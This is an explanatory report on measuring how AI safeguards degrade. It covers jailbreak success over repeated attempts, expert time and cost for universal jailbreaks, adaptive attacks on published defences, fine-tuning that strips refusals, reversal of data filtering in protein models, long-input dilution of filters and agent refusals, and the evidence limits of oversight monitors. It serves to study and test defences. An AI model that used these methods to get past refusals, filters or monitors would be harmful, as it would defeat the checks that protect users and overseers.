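If α differs between two attacks, the one that succeeds more often on the first attempt may succeed less often within a hundred attempts. Feng and colleagues found an example on GPT-4.1-mini. One attack used ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that gets around refusals. The other randomly changed the spelling and capitalization, as in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the random changes overtook it at N = 15. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

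The fitted values explain the crossing. For ADV-LLM, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, for a mean chance of success of about 27%. Because both parameters were below 1, the chances clustered near 0 and 1. ADV-LLM therefore succeeded on some requests almost every time and on others almost never, so repetition added little. For the random changes, α was 0.37 and β was 2.14. The mean chance was only about 15%, but fewer requests had a chance close to zero.

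A developer who ranked these attacks by ASR@1 would therefore put more work into stopping the one that does less damage over a long campaign. Rankings of safeguards can reverse in the same way, because a safeguard may lower the average chance of success per attempt mostly on requests where repeated attempts would still succeed.

### An exponent that drifts

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only an approximation and that its exponent keeps rising as N grows. His model comes from the physics of glasses, in which particles escape from traps by crossing energy barriers. Each request has a barrier E, and an attempt succeeds with an average probability of e^(−E). If the barriers follow a normal distribution across requests, the success chances follow a log-normal one. The share still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately the average of

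exp(−N · e^(−E))

over all requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the fitted barrier has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of 1.76. A request with the average barrier breaks on 1.2% of attempts. One that is a standard deviation harder breaks on 0.2%, and one that is two standard deviations harder on 0.04%.

A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with extremely small chances of success than a Beta distribution does. With a Beta distribution, the exponent changes at first but settles at α, while with a log-normal it never settles and, for very large N, rises roughly in proportion to log N. In the log-normal case, the last resistant requests therefore succeed sooner than a power law fitted to early attempts would suggest.

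Biroli tested this on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For the two main models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he used 400 requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. He created 100 altered versions of each request and sampled 300 answers to every version. In a separate run, he created 10,000 altered versions of each request and sampled one answer to each, to check forecasts made from the 100-version run.

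On the 7B model, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100 and 0.89 at 3,000. At an exponent of 0.49, making ten times as many attempts would leave about a third of the unbroken requests still unbroken. At 0.89, it would leave about an eighth. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Biroli's forecasts of the unbroken share were off by an average factor of about 1.2 for both models. The Beta method's forecasts were off by about 1.6 for one model and 1.9 for the other.

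These are errors in the unbroken share, so they can look much larger than the errors of Feng and colleagues, who measured ASR itself. If 1% of requests are unbroken, a forecast of 2% is wrong by a factor of two, but the ASR it implies is off by only one percentage point. A developer would still care a great deal about that factor of two if the unbroken requests were the most dangerous ones.

The evidence for a rising exponent is fairly good within the range Biroli tested. A rising exponent would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models and why the Beta method tends to underestimate. But Biroli's models are small. In most of his experiments, he also altered requests by adding noise to the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which an outside attacker cannot do. He repeated the test on one model with ordinary spelling changes,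 and the same form of curve fitted with different values. The statistical model also assumes that all altered versions come from the same random process, so it does not describe attackers who learn from each refusal.

### Does growth become exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a more abrupt change. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that also contained a string of text designed to weaken the model's refusals. For plain requests, the unbroken share fell like a power law. With the added string, it could fall much faster:

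1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The last factor, the exponential, appears when μ is greater than zero, which means that even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of breaking on every attempt. If that minimum is 1%, no more than 37% of requests can survive 100 attempts, and no more than 0.005% can survive 1,000.

Halder and colleagues attribute the change to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. A weak attack leaves some requests almost perfectly protected, which produces the slow power law. A strong attack raises the chance of success for every request, including the best protected. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the faster growth under attack, while GPT-Turbo 4.5, a stronger model, stayed close to the power law.

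Biroli offers a different explanation, that the test set is finite. Once N is large enough to break nearly all of the 400 requests, the unbroken share depends on the hardest one, whose chance of survival, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially with N. He drew random subsets of his requests and found that each followed the general curve until the unbroken share depended mainly on its hardest request. This happened later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the list were responsible.

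Both explanations can fit the same curve. A stronger attack or a weaker model raises the chance of success on the hardest request on the list, so the exponential stretch moves to a smaller N and may appear within the tested range. Biroli showed that a finite list can produce the effect, but he did not rerun the experiments of Halder and colleagues, so the list may not explain their result. Repeating their attack with a list several times as long would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the switch moved to a larger N, the list was probably the cause, and if it did not move, the minimum chance is probably real.

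An automated judge can also create an exponential stretch. If it wrongly labels 1% of refusals as harmful, every request appears to break at least 1% of the time, which is the condition Halder and colleagues describe. Biroli found signs of this with the 3B model. He read 97 answers to its 20 hardest requests that only his main judge had flagged, and 2 were harmful. The model's exponential stretch therefore came largely from the judge's mistakes. With a stricter judge, the stretch had not appeared by 10,000 attempts.

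### What counts as an attempt or a success

A judge's mistakes matter more as N increases, because one false flag in N attempts is enough to count a request as broken. On those 20 hardest requests, Biroli's main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have an ASR@100 of about 76%. Over the 10,000-attempt run on the 3B model, Biroli estimates that only 14% of the answers flagged by this judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. His curve had the same form under both judges, but the success rates differed greatly.

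Hughes and colleagues dealt with the problem by reading every answer their judge had flagged. This removed false successes but introduced another error. Their program stopped working on a request after its first apparent success, so if a reviewer later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full 10,000 attempts. They point out that this gave Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 a plateau that looked like a limit to the attack.

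The measured success rate also depends on how harmful an answer must be to count. Zhang and colleagues combined repeated attempts with a disguise for the request and succeeded on 67% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B under SAGE. When they counted only answers with operationally useful details, the rate was 24%. On Gemma-2-9B, the stricter criterion lowered the rate from 15% to 1%.

Attempts also have to differ from one another. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same text 100 times to a model whose randomness they had switched off, which amounted to roughly one attempt. They now recommend counting the distinct answers. After they turned the randomness back on, 97% to 100% of the answers in a typical set were distinct. A low count is not always a fault, though, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same standard refusal each time.

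The safeguard itself can be a source of randomness. SAGE relies on the model's own judgement of the request, which the model makes afresh each time, so every attempt gives the attacker another chance of a wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues removed the randomness from four models and measured the percentage by which the attack's reach fell. This percentage was 29 to 82 points higher under SAGE than with no defence. Under a defence in which a separate model gave a fixed verdict, it ranged from 5 points lower to 25 points higher than with no defence. They therefore recommend a separate, deterministic check, but they did not measure how much it would slow the system or how many harmless requests it would block.

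### Results for leading models

Some developers now publish attack success rates at several attempt budgets in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these figures are for prompt injection. They are percentages of test scenarios rather than of harmful requests, but the arithmetic is the same.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for Anthropic's leading model of late 2025 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every scenario had had the same 4.7% chance per attempt, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. We would expect the lower observed rate at 100 attempts if some scenarios were much harder than others. If the failure rate kept falling by the power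 law that fits the results at 10 and 100 attempts, about 79% of attacks would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The actual rate would be higher if the exponent rose with more attempts, or lower if some scenarios were unbreakable.

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported attack success rates by type of task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it used a computer's graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so the coding result is censored at 200 attempts.

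Later models did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
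| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

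The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a single curve. Even for one model, two or three budgets are too few to show whether the exponent is drifting or the curve is levelling off. The table has only one budget each for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so it does not show how they would fare after a thousand attempts.

Some published figures look like ASR@N but measure something else. Anthropic tested the browser version of Opus 4.5 with an attacker that had 100 attempts per scenario, and reported that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against its newest safeguards. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded could be as low as about 1.4%, if the successes were all in the same few scenarios, or many times higher if they were spread out. The system card for Opus 4.8 gives both kinds of rate, as VentureBeat explains. When the model reasoned before acting, 31.5% of individual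 attacks on its browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score for known attacks on one type of connection to outside data.

The attacker in Anthropic's browser test was also adaptive, so it could change its approach in response to earlier results. Its hundredth attempt may therefore have had a better chance of succeeding than its first, even against the same scenario. The rule that doubling the attempts can at most double the success rate does not hold for such an attacker, because one discovery can make every later attempt succeed.

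## Skilled effort and changes to the model's weights

A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, unlike a script that resends one request. A change that gets one request through will often work for others, so skilled attackers look for a universal jailbreak. The natural stress variable is the number of hours they spend looking.

### One discovery, many requests

Suppose an expert tests a model with 100 harmful requests. The model answers two or three of them for the first six hours. The expert then finds a universal jailbreak in the seventh hour, and the model answers 90. The failure rate stays almost flat and then jumps, so the time to a universal jailbreak measures the distance to a cliff edge.

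Averaging results across experts can hide the jump. If ten experts each find a jailbreak at a different time between hour 3 and hour 30, the average failure rate climbs steadily and looks like graceful degradation, even though every expert saw a sudden collapse. Testers can avoid this by plotting a separate line for each expert, as Clymer and colleagues do in their safety case.

If attackers share what they find, the fastest one matters most. In the earlier example, experts take a median of 40 hours to break the filter, with a spread of 0.6 between experts. The fastest of 1,000 such experts would typically need about 6 hours.

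### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. The institute's red team, which plays the part of attackers, tried to get answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a weakness that was already public. On the newer one, an expert needed more than 7 hours and had to invent a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

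A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a strong conclusion to draw from the one time the institute published for each system, since another expert might have been much faster or slower. Plotting a degradation curve for either system would require measuring the share of experts who break it within one hour, two hours, four hours and so on.

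If experts' times on the same system vary with a spread of 0.6, as in the example above, a rough calculation gives a 95% range of about 8 to 220 for the true ratio between the two systems. The newer system was therefore almost certainly harder to break, but the figure of 40 is very uncertain. The two times also aren't directly comparable, because the 7 hours includes finding the weakness, while the 10 minutes leaves out the time someone else spent finding the public one. If the newer jailbreak became public and the developer did not fix it, the time for the newer system would also drop to minutes.

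The system and the subject also make a large difference. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) gave rounded figures from the same team, which he leads. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. A published summary of the talk adds that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

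The AI Security Institute attributes most of this variation to how much work each company puts into its safeguards. Some developers add monitoring models that cover biology and little else, which would explain why the same chatbot can be robust on one subject and weak on another. The institute also found that, even within a subject, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

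The institute found that more capable models resisted attacks only slightly better on average. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Competitors had already written these attacks, so the comparison does not show how capability affects the hours needed to find a new one.

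The newest published time is about six hours, similar to the 7 hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story from May, reports that the red team took that long to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team sought hacking advice this time, so we can't tell from this figure whether safeguards against biological misuse had become stronger or weaker.

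### Prices for 2026 models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in dollars instead. The team, which works with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 by hand. The team counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five subjects.

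| Model, July 2026 | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are censored. With no success in 1,000 random attacks, the testers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such combinations work. The corresponding lower bound on cost is $14,000, and the true cost could be far higher.

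Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were about 2% and 46%. Random and expert attacks did well in the same subjects, so the expert mostly found better ways to exploit the same weaknesses. The prices in the table don't include the years the expert spent learning what works, and they apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

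FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the technical results. It says $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested. In the technical report, an attack only had to reach 75% in one subject, and none of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 reached 75% in biology.

Grok 4.5's zero in biology is weaker evidence than it looks. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human reviewers, they found that it had missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology. If it missed the same share for every attack, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. Ten expert attacks on the previous version, Grok 4.3, reached the bar in biology, so the judge's error rate probably varies from attack to attack. Grok 4.5 may well be safer in this respect, but a count can't establish that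 when it relies on a strict cut-off and a judge that misses a third of successes.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

The FAR.AI tests also exclude attacks that adapt to the model's responses. They are fixed tests, in which the tester prepares the attacks in advance and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

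*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. It used several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that try to keep the model's attention on the user's own instructions, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

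These results give only the two ends of a degradation curve. The fixed test shows the failure rate when the attacker does not adapt, and the adaptive test shows it when the attacker's effort is almost unlimited. Nasr and colleagues say they did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. One defence might have collapsed after an hour and another declined over several weeks.

Some researchers argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can defeat it in 24 hours. That standard is sensible for cryptography, where breaking a defence can require more computation than anyone has, but it is probably too strict for a chatbot. A safeguard that takes a day of skilled work to defeat would still stop many people who could otherwise have got a dangerous answer in a minute. An operator therefore needs to know whether defeating a safeguard takes an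 hour, a day or a month.

Developers can run adaptive tests themselves, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't skilled enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences meant to stop small changes to an input from making a classifier give a wrong answer. The developers had tried to test these defences adaptively, but Tramer's team got around all 13. A tester who reports that a safeguard survived 50 hours of adaptive attack therefore also needs to report who the attackers were.

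In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A method like that can suddenly cut the expert time an attack requires.

### When attackers can change the weights

So far the attacker could only send material to a model that someone else was running. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a private copy. The attacker can then leave out separate filters and monitors, and can remove refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. The developer can't repair copies people have already downloaded. The stress variable is now how much the attacker changes the weights, or how much training that takes.

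An early study found a cliff edge in the weights themselves. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, took four small open models, shifted their weights in random directions, and measured the attack success rate after each shift:

f(α) = S(θ + α·d)

Here θ stands for the original weights and d for a random direction, scaled in each layer to match the size of that layer's weights. α sets how far the weights move, so α = 0.1 shifts every layer by a tenth of its own size. S is the attack success rate. For small values of α, the models kept refusing harmful requests. Beyond a certain distance, their refusals collapsed in what Peng's team describes as a sharp, step-like drop. The team named the safe region the "safety basin". The models' general abilities declined gradually as the weights moved.

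*AsFT* (2025), a later paper on safer fine-tuning, defines the basin more formally as the set of weight changes, within stated limits, for which the attack success rate stays at or below a chosen level. The edge of the basin is then a failure threshold measured in weight change.

The collapse calls for some caution because Peng and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it lacked the usual refusal phrases. They report that the models still wrote fluently outside the basin, but a fluent answer can be wrong or useless. They also tested only 20 steps along each axis, so the drop could be somewhat more gradual than it appears.

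Attackers are a larger problem than random changes to the weights because they choose training examples that push the model towards compliance. A model can tolerate a large random shift in its weights but fail after a much smaller shift towards compliance. The same paper shows that this takes little training. Peng's team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on sets of harmful examples and then tested it with 520 harmful requests.

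| Harmful training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% |
| 100 | 95.4% |

Most of the damage happened before the tenth example, so testers who started at ten would have measured only the flat top of the curve. A logistic curve through the results for 10 and 100 examples has a slope of only 0.4 logits per doubling, which is gentler than the slope for the gradual filter described earlier.

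Peng's team also fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, and it kept refusing nearly all harmful requests. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could add safe examples to every customer's data. This defense doesn't help with downloaded weights, because the attacker chooses the training data.

### Removing knowledge before training

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Developers can instead remove the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more data than undoing refusal training.

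O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with language models of 6.9 billion weights. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main training set. The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons, and their other abilities did not suffer. They resisted fine-tuning on biological texts for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Safeguards added after the main training withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning, and earlier ones had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

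The protection did not stop the models from using the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt. Adding a method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The institute and its partners therefore tested how long the protection lasts in protein models, which learn from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training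 data. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until those models predicted viral sequences as well as the unfiltered ones.

| Parameters | Computation needed (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The table gives ranges because the researchers checked the models only at intervals, so they know only that recovery happened between two checks. The costs for the smaller models are based on the same price for computing time as the paper's figure for the largest model.

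Filtering worked as intended until someone tried to reverse it. The effort needed to reverse it rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Their results give limited support for this. Going from 150 million to 650 million parameters raised the effort 9- to 16-fold, while a similar proportional increase to 3 billion raised it only 3- to 6-fold. With one training run per model, it is hard to know whether that slowdown is real.

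The table also includes the group of viruses on which performance was most expensive to recover, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. Recovering the 650-million-parameter model's performance on dangerous pathogens cost about $4 to $6. For influenza A, performance had already recovered by the first check, at a cost of no more than about $2. A developer who reported only the average or the most expensive group would overstate the protection for dangerous pathogens, where it matters most.

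A scientist with no interest in viruses could also weaken the safeguard by accident, through ordinary fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of the model's original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

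Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports on a separate study of filtered biological models. That study found that harmful knowledge may persist in the models' hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. If so, some attackers may not need to replace all the missing data. But none of these studies measured whether the recovered abilities would help someone cause harm. Maiwald's team also point out that they used proteins from public databases. Suitable data for other dangerous subjects could be much harder to find.

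### Comparing hours, dollars, computation and steps

The results above use four units of effort, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | 7 hours for a universal jailbreak | The expert's training and earlier public discoveries |
| Money | $58 for a universal jailbreak | The cost of building the attack software |
| Computation | 14–24 exaFLOPs to reverse a filter | Finding the data and knowing how to train a model |
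| Fine-tuning steps | 10,000 steps against a filtered model | The size of the model and of each step |

Steps are the least comparable measure because their size varies. O'Brien's team used about 30,000 tokens per step, and Maiwald's team used about 262,000. Measured by computation, the largest protein model was at least as hard to restore as the language model. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the language model's 10,000 steps took about 13 exaFLOPs, while the protein model needed 14 to 24. Comparing steps alone might suggest that the language model's filter was two or three times as durable, because the protein model recovered after roughly 3,000 to 5,000 steps.

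The same 10,000 steps can also suggest strong or weak protection, depending on whether the effort is measured in steps or dollars. O'Brien and colleagues present them as evidence of resistance, and compared with a few hundred steps they are. Maiwald and colleagues say an attacker needs them to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs about $50. Both descriptions are fair, because filtering was a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but anyone with suitable data and the skill to train a model could still undo it cheaply.

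Expert hours and fine-tuning can both be converted to dollars, but the conversion requires assumptions. If an expert charges $150 an hour, the 7-hour jailbreak costs about $1,050, more than fine-tuning the protein model, and the 10-minute one costs $25. But an attacker may not find an expert willing to do the work, whereas anyone with a credit card can rent a graphics chip. The dollar figures can also change while the safeguard stays the same, because cheaper chips lower the cost of fine-tuning and a published jailbreak reduces the hours needed.

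Testers should therefore record the original quantities, such as hours, tokens and operations, and give the price separately as a dated estimate. They should also state whether the effort has to be repeated. A developer who discovers a jailbreak on a hosted model can block it, and the attacker then has to look for another. Someone who reverses a filter on an open-weight model can post the altered weights online, where others can use them without repeating the work.

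## Long inputs and long conversations

Long inputs and long conversations can strain a safeguard even when no one is attacking it. A lawyer may paste a 300-page contract into a chatbot, and someone in distress may talk to one for weeks. Testers usually measure input length in tokens and conversation length in turns. Most safety tests use one short request, which is near the low end of both scales.

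Developers mostly train safeguards such as filters and probes on short text, so long inputs are unlike most of the training data. The system's instructions or the user's request may also be tens of thousands of tokens away from where the model starts its answer, and models tend to use distant text less well. Harmless material can also dilute a harmful signal. One dangerous paragraph might be half of an email but only a thousandth of a long report.

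### Diluted signals in filters

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured dilution in 15 filter configurations. They surrounded short harmful samples with harmless Wikipedia text until each input had between 256 and 32,768 words. On average, the filters caught 50 percentage points fewer of the harmful samples at the greatest length than at the shortest. The share they missed rose in very different ways:

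| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 14% | 24% | 86% | 98% | 99.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 45% | 75% | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 8% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 31% |

WildGuard did slightly better than GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words and was nearly useless at 16,384. Most of its collapse happened between 1,024 and 4,096 words, where its slope was about 1.5 logits per doubling of length, compared with 0.3 below 1,024 words. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard never reached a 50% miss rate, so its 50% threshold is censored at 32,768 words.

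To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues also filled whole inputs with copies of the same harmful sample. The average share of harmful inputs that the filters caught fell from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, and from 85% to 68% with copies. About a third of the loss therefore remained without dilution.

Length can also cause false alarms. WildGuard's false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 43%, largely because it often failed to produce a readable verdict on the longest inputs. Chen and colleagues counted an unreadable verdict as an error whether the input was harmful or harmless. In a real system, the effect of an unreadable verdict would depend on whether the filter then allows the input or blocks it.

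Splitting a long input into pieces and checking each one improved the average result of six filters by 22%. But every piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless documents that have 64 pieces. Testers therefore need to measure false alarms per document after the split.

### Agents with padded tasks

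Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested refusal training in AI agents. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, that an agent carries out in several steps with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text to each task, or 800,000 for one model, and ran harmless tasks with the same padding for comparison. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

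| Model | Stated input limit (tokens) | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by about 10 points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit |
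| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 | Very high throughout, tested to 150,000 |

Grok 4 Fast's task performance has a cliff edge. Within one doubling of input length, it lost most of its ability to do even harmless tasks, and at 200,000 tokens it scored zero. GPT-4.1-nano declined more slowly and still completed some tasks at 200,000 tokens. Grok's stated limit was twice GPT-4.1-nano's, so the stated limits were a poor guide to how long an input either model could handle.

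The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok's refusal rate fell. The abstract reports a drop from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens. The results section describes a gradual decline that began after 5,000 tokens and halved the rate by 200,000, which would leave it near 40%. The rest of the paper doesn't settle which is right, so the safest conclusion is that the rate at least halved.

The effect of padding also depends on its type and position, not only on its length in tokens. Both Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano declined faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before, probably because the instructions were then further from the response. GPT-4.1-nano declined least when the padding was passages from novels and most when it was a list of other tasks. Anyone who publishes a threshold in tokens should therefore also report the type and position of the padding.

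### When lost ability looks like safety

Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level at 200,000 tokens. An agent can fail a harmful task because it refuses or because it is no longer able to do it. The model's success on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.50 × 0.63, or 0.32, which is close to the observed third. Lost ability therefore explains at least as much of the fall as refusal does, and a tester who plotted only the harmful-task score could mistake all of it for improved safety.

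Even the extra refusals may not be evidence of better judgement. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability had fallen further.

Grok 4 Fast showed the opposite pattern at 200,000 tokens: it refused less often but could not finish the work. This inability provides only accidental protection, which a later model that handled long inputs better would lose. Some agents also refused only after they had started using their tools. The share of these late refusals grew with length, especially for Grok, so testers should record what an agent did before it refused.

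A model can also become less safe without becoming less capable. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests hidden in up to 64,000 tokens of book text. When a request appeared whole, the average share of safe answers fell only from 100% to 95%, although for Gemini 3 Flash it fell to 55%. When a model had to piece the request together from fragments, the average was 55% with no added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000, so almost all of the average decline occurred within the first 16,000 tokens.

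Fu and colleagues used harmless tasks to check whether the models could still put the fragments together. On the hardest type of puzzle, GPT-oss-20b solved all the harmless versions at every length, so it could still combine the fragments, but its share of safe answers to the harmful versions fell from 86% to 40% as the inputs got longer. More reasoning before the answer helped a related model, GPT-oss-120b. At 64,000 tokens, its share of safe answers rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 63% with high effort. Splitting the input for a filter would help less against this attack, because no single fragment contains the whole request.

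### Missing evidence and unused evidence

A monitor may fail on a long transcript because it overlooks the evidence or because the transcript doesn't contain any. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) separates these causes for monitors that check whether a chatbot has leaked one customer's data to another. If the chatbot gives a customer a plausible delivery address, the monitor can't tell from the transcript alone whose address it is.

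Let P₀ be the distribution of transcripts without a leak and P₁ the distribution with one. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean transcripts that it approves. For any monitor that sees one transcript,

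BA ≤ ½ + ½TV

If A is the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. The difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between P₀ and P₁, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. When TV is 0, even a perfect reasoner scores 50%. When TV is 0.5, the best possible score is 75%, so a monitor that scores 60% is 15 points below the maximum.

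Xu divides the shortfall, 1 − BA, into three parts. TV_H is the largest difference that monitors with a given amount of background knowledge could detect.

| Part of the shortfall | Cause |
|---|---|
| ½ − ½TV | The transcript doesn't contain the evidence |
| ½(TV − TV_H) | The monitor lacks the knowledge to recognise the evidence |
| ½ + ½TV_H − BA | The monitor doesn't use evidence it could recognise |

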